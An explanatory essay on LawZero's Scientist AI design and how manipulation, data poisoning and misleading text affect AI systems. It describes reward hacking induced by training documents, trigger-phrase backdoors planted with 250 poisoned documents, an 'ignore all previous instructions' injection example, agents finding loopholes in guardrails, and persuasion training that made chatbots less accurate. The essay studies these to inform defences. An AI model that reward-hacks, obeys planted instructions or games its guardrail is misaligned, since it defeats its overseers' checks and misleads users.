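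A probe can be consistent and decisive without reporting the truth. Suppose the question is whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. A probe that gives 0.02 to "yes" and 0.98 to "no" has a penalty of 0.0004. A probe that reports the opinion of someone who believes it does, giving 0.98 to "yes" and 0.02 to "no", has the same penalty. Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe gets a perfect score by reporting that property. In one of their experiments, they added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the method produced a probe for Alice's opinion instead of one for whether the review was positive.

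Training a probe on known answers avoids the arbitrary choice, but the probe may learn something that only correlates with truth in the training examples. Negation is a common test for this. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses 748 pairs of simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", together with negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". It trains a probe on the simple statements and applies it to the negated ones to see whether a single direction in the network works for both.

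The study aims to compare what a network represents with what it answers, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a next-token predictor into an assistant. It concludes that post-training changes how models turn what they represent into answers. For negated statements, it could make the comparison in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two openly available models. On a third set of statements, about more varied facts, post-training changed every model's answers too little for a comparison. So the gap between representation and answer depends on the kind of judgement, and it may be small for plain factual statements.

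Even a perfect probe would detect only what the network treats as true. When Slocum and colleagues implanted plausible falsehoods in a model by training it on many documents, probes often couldn't distinguish them from the model's genuine knowledge. There may be no difference between the two inside the network. A probe can catch a chatbot that tells a nervous user knuckle cracking is harmful despite having learned that the habit is harmless, but not one that has learned the myth.

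The problem with the probe for Alice's opinion could also arise in Scientist AI, even though its latent variables have names from the start. A variable named after a fact could be just as consistent and still represent what a person thinks, as with the human simulator.

### The experiments LawZero has planned

In April 2026, Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualized data with the Scientist AI objective. It would compare each with an existing open model of the same size, trained on the same data in the ordinary way. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger pretrained model, preferably one that hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, with the new objective and data. Bengio hopes to see deception fall as fine-tuning continues while capability stays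 the same.

Small models trained from scratch satisfy more of the conditions of the mathematical argument, but they can't compete with leading systems. Fine-tuned models could compete, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to them because they start as imitators. Bengio and colleagues still say fine-tuning experiments could provide evidence that the approach improves safety and reasoning.

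LawZero has already run into a problem with standard tests. Bengio said that most open models score lower after a little fine-tuning on anything at all, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores therefore wouldn't show that the Scientist AI objective had made a model less capable. One control would be to fine-tune a copy of the same model on an equal amount of ordinary text and compare the two.

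By early December 2026, LawZero had not announced results from either experiment. Its July press release refers to proposed experiments. That month, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it called essential to training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page covers a different topic, showing that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity during a sentence and identify the sentence.

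Tests of deception alone wouldn't show what happens to shared errors, because a system can repeat a myth without being deceptive. The experiment with small models could, because LawZero controls all their training data. It could remove the X-ray study and every text that debunks the myth about knuckles, keep the warnings and the rest of medicine, and compare the two models. If the imitator and the Predictor both gave the myth a probability of 0.9, the new objective would have achieved little on this point. If the Predictor gave 0.4, the rest of the data would have given it some reason for doubt. One myth would prove nothing, but a few hundred would be informative, particularly if they were mixed with equally popular true beliefs so that a Predictor couldn't do well by doubting everything.

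Testing a Predictor on errors that people have since corrected would require training it only on old texts. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. Their developers warn that, as imitation models, they reproduce the racism and misogyny of the period. Training on only old text is therefore feasible at the size LawZero has in mind, but nobody appears to have trained a Predictor this way yet.

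LawZero may collect some of the necessary data anyway. When Wiblin asked how to make an existing model more like Scientist AI without reinforcement learning, Bengio agreed that the model could learn to predict past events using only data from before they happened. Such events provide verified records from outside mathematics and computing. Some can also be used to test popular beliefs. For instance, someone who believes that stress causes ulcers would poorly predict what happens when doctors treat ulcer patients with antibiotics.

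The table shows where the belief about knuckles ends up in each of the four designs. The last design has three rows, one for each place the belief can occupy.

| Design | Where the error sits | What the user sees | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token imitation | In the model's account of what people write | The myth, when the context suggests a writer who believes it | A context that suggests a better-informed writer, if such writers exist |
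| Training on human approval | In the evaluators' ratings | Agreement with whatever the user seems to believe | Evaluators who know the facts and reward corrections |
| Next-token training with source labels | In the sources that the model has learned to trust | The myth, if the best sources repeat it | Checked answers on the same subject |
| Explicit Bayesian answering: reliability | In an estimate carried over from subjects that are easier to check | A probability that is too high, and rises with every independent warning | Verified records on similar subjects |
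| Explicit Bayesian answering: prior | In the initial odds between the theories | A probability that hardly changes as more warnings come in | Measurements that the theories predict differently |
| Explicit Bayesian answering: sorting | In the verified records | Certainty, and less trust in people who deny the myth | Removing the record, or allowing for the chance that it is wrong |

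## Where manipulation enters each design

A manipulator chooses words for their effect on a particular reader, and that reader may now be an AI system. By contrast, a parent who wrongly believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will give anyone the same warning. Manipulation can affect a system's answers in four ways. The system may learn manipulative behaviour from its training data. People may write text to change its conclusions. A user may ask it what a skilled persuader would say. Finally, even a true answer can change what its readers do, sometimes in a way that makes the answer come true.

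### Learning bad behaviour from text

Human writing includes many letters by con artists, and next-token imitation trains a model to continue them as well as any other text. Text that only describes bad behaviour can also induce it. Hu, Wright and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers had an LLM write two collections of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. In one, Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. Neither collection contained examples of the behaviour, and both used the related vocabulary about equally often.

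The researchers trained several models further on documents in which Claude cheats or on documents in which it doesn't, then gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and a model failed if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The largest model in the main series cheated 4.7% of the time before the extra training, 9.1% after training on the cheating documents, and 3.5% after training on the others. One smaller model didn't get worse, and the researchers don't know why. In a separate test, the cheating documents also made a Claude Haiku model more likely to give political answers that matched the user's views.

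Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They used up to 150 million tokens of artificial text, and realistic assistant training afterwards removed most of the worst effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after varying the original training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened but didn't eliminate these effects.

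LawZero cites Anthropic's finding and argues that contextualization blocks the problem, because the Predictor has no incentive to imitate text that its data mark as a communication act. The experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests why this might work. Their models had no examples of cheating to copy, but they learned about Claude from documents and then had to act as Claude. A Predictor trained on contextualized versions of the same documents might conclude that Claude cheats. It should then give a higher probability to "Claude will exaggerate the phone's battery life", but it would have no reason to change its estimate of how long the battery lasts.

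LawZero's argument is therefore plausible for questions about the world, but not for questions about what people would write. Nobody has tested whether a trained network would keep the two kinds of answer separate. Tice and colleagues have released their data, so one could test this by contextualizing the documents about misbehaving AI, training one small Predictor with them and another without, and comparing their answers to questions about harm.

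### Text written to change the answer

Poisoning means planting text in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text an attacker needs. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

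Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to poison models of every size, though 100 was not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. These results suggest that extra clean data protects large models much less than earlier research implied. That research had assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack.

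However, getting a model to produce gibberish after an invented trigger phrase is very different from giving it a false belief. No other text on the web shows what should follow the phrase, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. A model learns about knuckle cracking and arthritis from X-ray studies and everything else people have written about joints, so 250 planted documents would probably do much less to convince it that one causes the other. It would be easier to plant a false claim about a village spring that hardly anyone has written about.

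Some people are already trying to influence AI systems through the web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. Other campaigns spread propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of tests. Pravda publishes millions of articles that few people read, so some researchers suspect that it writes mainly for machines.

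Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less of this in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* In their tests, chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to websites linked to Kremlin disinformation in 8%. This happened mostly on subjects that better sources hadn't covered, so the researchers blame gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a falsehood in a response may not have come from the training data.

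When an audience member asked Bengio about poisoning at his 2025 talk, he replied that a planted page would enter the data only as a communication act, with its source and date. He added that developers must secure the collection process so that each page's recorded source is correct. He also thinks many poisoning problems arise because LLMs confuse instructions with data. Scientist AI would use a different syntax for each. If a web page contains "ignore all previous instructions", the system would learn only that somebody wrote those words.

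Separating instructions from data helps against planted commands, but not against false claims such as "the water relieves gout." Protection against those has to come from information about the sources, including which ones have a common origin. Suppose an attacker puts up 250 pages praising the water, each of which would alone multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.1. If the Predictor treats the pages as independent, together they multiply the odds by about 22 billion. If it infers that one person wrote them all, the odds hardly change. Secure collection can confirm that each page came from its stated address, but not who is paying for the 250 addresses.

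An LLM trained on text without source labels has even less information to use. It can detect that the pages resemble one another, but nothing in its training requires it to assess whether they are good evidence.

Bengio and colleagues expect only partial robustness to poisoning. They don't rule out attacks that systematically distort the training data or fool the contextualization process, which could then place a falsehood among the verified records. Their formal analysis also requires that nobody has adversarially curated the data so that using the posterior has a particular effect. They think such an attack would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. The exclusion is still large because their accuracy results compare the Predictor with the posterior. If a propaganda campaign succeeds in shifting the posterior, a Predictor that gives the campaign's answer counts as accurate.

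### Why liars are harder to model than people who are wrong

A system can estimate from past texts how often a certain kind of person makes honest mistakes, and the estimate won't change how that person writes. A strategic speaker predicts how the system will react to a text and may well write differently as a result. If the system learns that long posts with references are usually reliable, liars have a reason to write them. The probability that a liar would write a given text then depends on the system's own model of speakers, so the likelihood ratio it learned from older posts no longer applies.

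Suppose the hotel by the spring secretly sets up a local news website. For a year the site publishes only bus times and road closures, in 50 reports that are all correct. Then it reports that the spring water relieves gout, a claim X that we had given a probability of 0.2. How much the report should change our minds depends on what we assume about such websites.

| Assumption about local news websites | Likelihood ratio of the gout report | Probability of X afterwards |
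|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about buses shows accuracy about everything | 51 | 0.93 |
| One in ten secretly works for the hotel, and these are as accurate about buses as honest sites | 8.3 | 0.68 |
| One in ten secretly works for the hotel, and these are more accurate about buses than honest sites | 1.6 | 0.29 |

In the first row, the reader starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. After 50 correct reports out of 50, Bayes' rule gives a 51/52 chance that the next report is correct, so the gout report multiplies the odds of X by 51.

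In the second row, honest sites are right 98% of the time about everything. A site that works for the hotel is right equally often about buses, but always praises the water. The bus reports don't help the reader tell the two apart, so the chance that this site works for the hotel stays at 10%. Even thousands of correct bus reports couldn't raise the likelihood ratio above 10, because a tenth of sites with that record would praise the water whether it works or not.

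In the third row, an honest site gets 95% of its reports right, so it has only an 8% chance of publishing 50 without a mistake. The hotel's site makes no mistakes, because the hotel needs readers to trust the site and pays someone to check every bus time. The perfect record therefore raises the probability that the site works for the hotel from 0.10 to 0.59, which makes the gout report less convincing.

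The reader in the first row is also slow to learn from being fooled. If somebody proves the gout report false, the site still has 50 correct reports out of 51, and its next falsehood would multiply the odds by about 25. Most claims about miracle springs never get a proper test, so the hotel may not lose even that much credibility.

The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses how an enemy who wants to pass for a friend has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, and to lie when a lie becomes valuable enough. A system that learns how reliable people are from everyday, easily checked claims may therefore be observing liars while they still have reason to tell the truth.

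The Scientist AI design offers a possible solution, because its designers want it to learn causes. Bengio and colleagues require that the mechanisms behind future events be the same as those behind past ones. The news site's accuracy can change overnight, but people have always tended to promote beliefs that make them money. A Predictor that had learned this could give less weight to the site's first report about the water, particularly if the Explainer proposed "the hotel owns the site".

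Even so, the Predictor would learn about deception from text that people wrote mostly to deceive one another. Once it is in use, people will have reasons to deceive the Predictor itself, and they can practise. A hotel with access to the system could try 500 versions of an article and publish the one that raises X the most. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it couldn't detect the repeated attempts unless the surrounding program included them in the query.

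The guardrail faces similar opponents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning might find a loophole if it could learn from the guardrail's past rejections. He called the completely adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail will be perfect. For agents that LawZero builds, he plans to train the agent and the guardrail as one network and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. This wouldn't stop the hotel, because LawZero doesn't train the hotel's writers.

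### Asking for a persuader's words

Suppose the hotel wants a letter that will persuade Mrs Weber, who has gout and doubts that the water helps, to book a week's stay. An LLM can write one, unless its developers have trained it to refuse. A user of Scientist AI could also get one by repeatedly asking what a skilled persuader would write, which would use the Predictor's imitation model.

Bengio accepts this. He also accepts that a program could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, but he replies that people would have chosen that agency deliberately. Anyone who doesn't want it can ask only factual questions.

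However, factual questions are enough for the hotel. It could have an ordinary LLM write 1,000 letters and ask the Predictor about each: "If Mrs Weber receives this letter, she will book a week at the hotel." This is a statement about the world, so the Predictor should judge its probability as accurately as it can. If 999 of the letters have a 5% chance of success and one has a 30% chance, the hotel will find the best one. The Predictor hasn't lied or written any of the letters, but the hotel relies on its accuracy to choose the most persuasive one.

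The design's main defence is to check the likely effects of an answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will. Before showing the user that number, the system estimates the chance that releasing it will cause harm and compares this with the risk of giving no answer. If the chance of harm is 30%, the system withholds the number.

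A persuasive letter does far less harm than a toxin, so a threshold that blocks dangerous recipes may let thousands of letters through. In the formal version, the guardrail measures how much an answer raises the log-odds of harm. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, but a hundred such answers, if their effects added up, would multiply the odds by about 150 and raise a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of individually acceptable answers could add up like this. They say that developers must check or assume that the total is acceptable for each use, and suggest a risk budget shared among the answers.

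The safety argument for an honest Predictor doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody could simply remove the guardrail. He also said AI is getting very good at persuasion, and that a small group could use it to shape public opinion and hold on to power. He thinks this concentration of power is probably more likely than losing control of AI, and that preventing it will take international agreements as well as technical work.

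### True answers that change what happens

LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts his own team's World Cup results. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. LawZero argues that the Predictor would not have the goal of making its predictions come true, because nothing in its training rewards it for the consequences of its answers. But a prediction can affect events even if the system making it has no goals.

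Suppose someone asks whether the hotel will close this year. If the system publishes a probability of 0.5 or more, worried guests will cancel and the hotel will have a 90% chance of closing. If it publishes a lower number, they will keep their bookings and the chance will be 10%. The published number q is accurate if

$$q = P(\text{the hotel closes} \mid \text{the system publishes } q)$$

This equation has two solutions, 0.1 and 0.9. Either forecast would be accurate if the system published it, but the hotel's owner would strongly prefer 0.1. Accuracy alone therefore can't determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme toy example, in which any probability between one quarter and three quarters becomes correct once published.

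Their design treats publishing an answer as an action that can change the future. It requires training the Predictor to estimate what would happen if the system published 0.1, 0.9 or nothing at all. When several numbers would be accurate if published, the *scaffold*, a program that queries the Predictor and decides what to release, chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it might choose the number with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The published answer still influences events, but the reasons for choosing it are written down.

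Sometimes no published forecast can match the probability that results from publishing it. If a forecast of 50% or more led the town to rescue the hotel, the chance of closure might be 10% after a high forecast and 90% after a low one. A forecast of about 50% would then have the smallest error, 40 percentage points in either direction. The designers allow the scaffold to choose such a compromise. It could also withhold the forecast, although guests might take the silence as a bad sign. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where giving no answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

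An LLM's answers can be self-fulfilling too. Basic next-token training doesn't reward the model for influencing readers, but it also doesn't require the model to predict how publishing an answer would change the outcome. Training on human approval is riskier because it rewards the model for its effect on the reader. The Scientist AI design excludes any such reward but allows later events to enter the data for a future training run. If the system publishes 0.9 and the hotel closes, its next version could learn from a closure that the forecast helped to cause. To interpret the closure correctly, that version would also need information about the forecast.

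Recent experiments show how strongly AI can influence people when used to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts by up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had persuaders try to steer quiz-takers towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive in both directions than human persuaders with a financial incentive.

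Posterior-predictive training doesn't reward persuasion, so it avoids the pressure that may have made the political chatbots less accurate. But the way a system presents its answers can still mislead people. Scientist AI can show the Explainer's statements next to a probability to help readers understand where the number came from. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI, describes research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Readers might therefore trust a wrong answer about the spring more if it came with plausible reasons.

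The same paper cites Kim and colleagues, who found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. Contextualized data include the source of each communication act, so Scientist AI could show readers who made a claim as well as how probable it was. Someone who asked about the water would see how much of the praise came from the hotel, provided the system knew who owned the news website.
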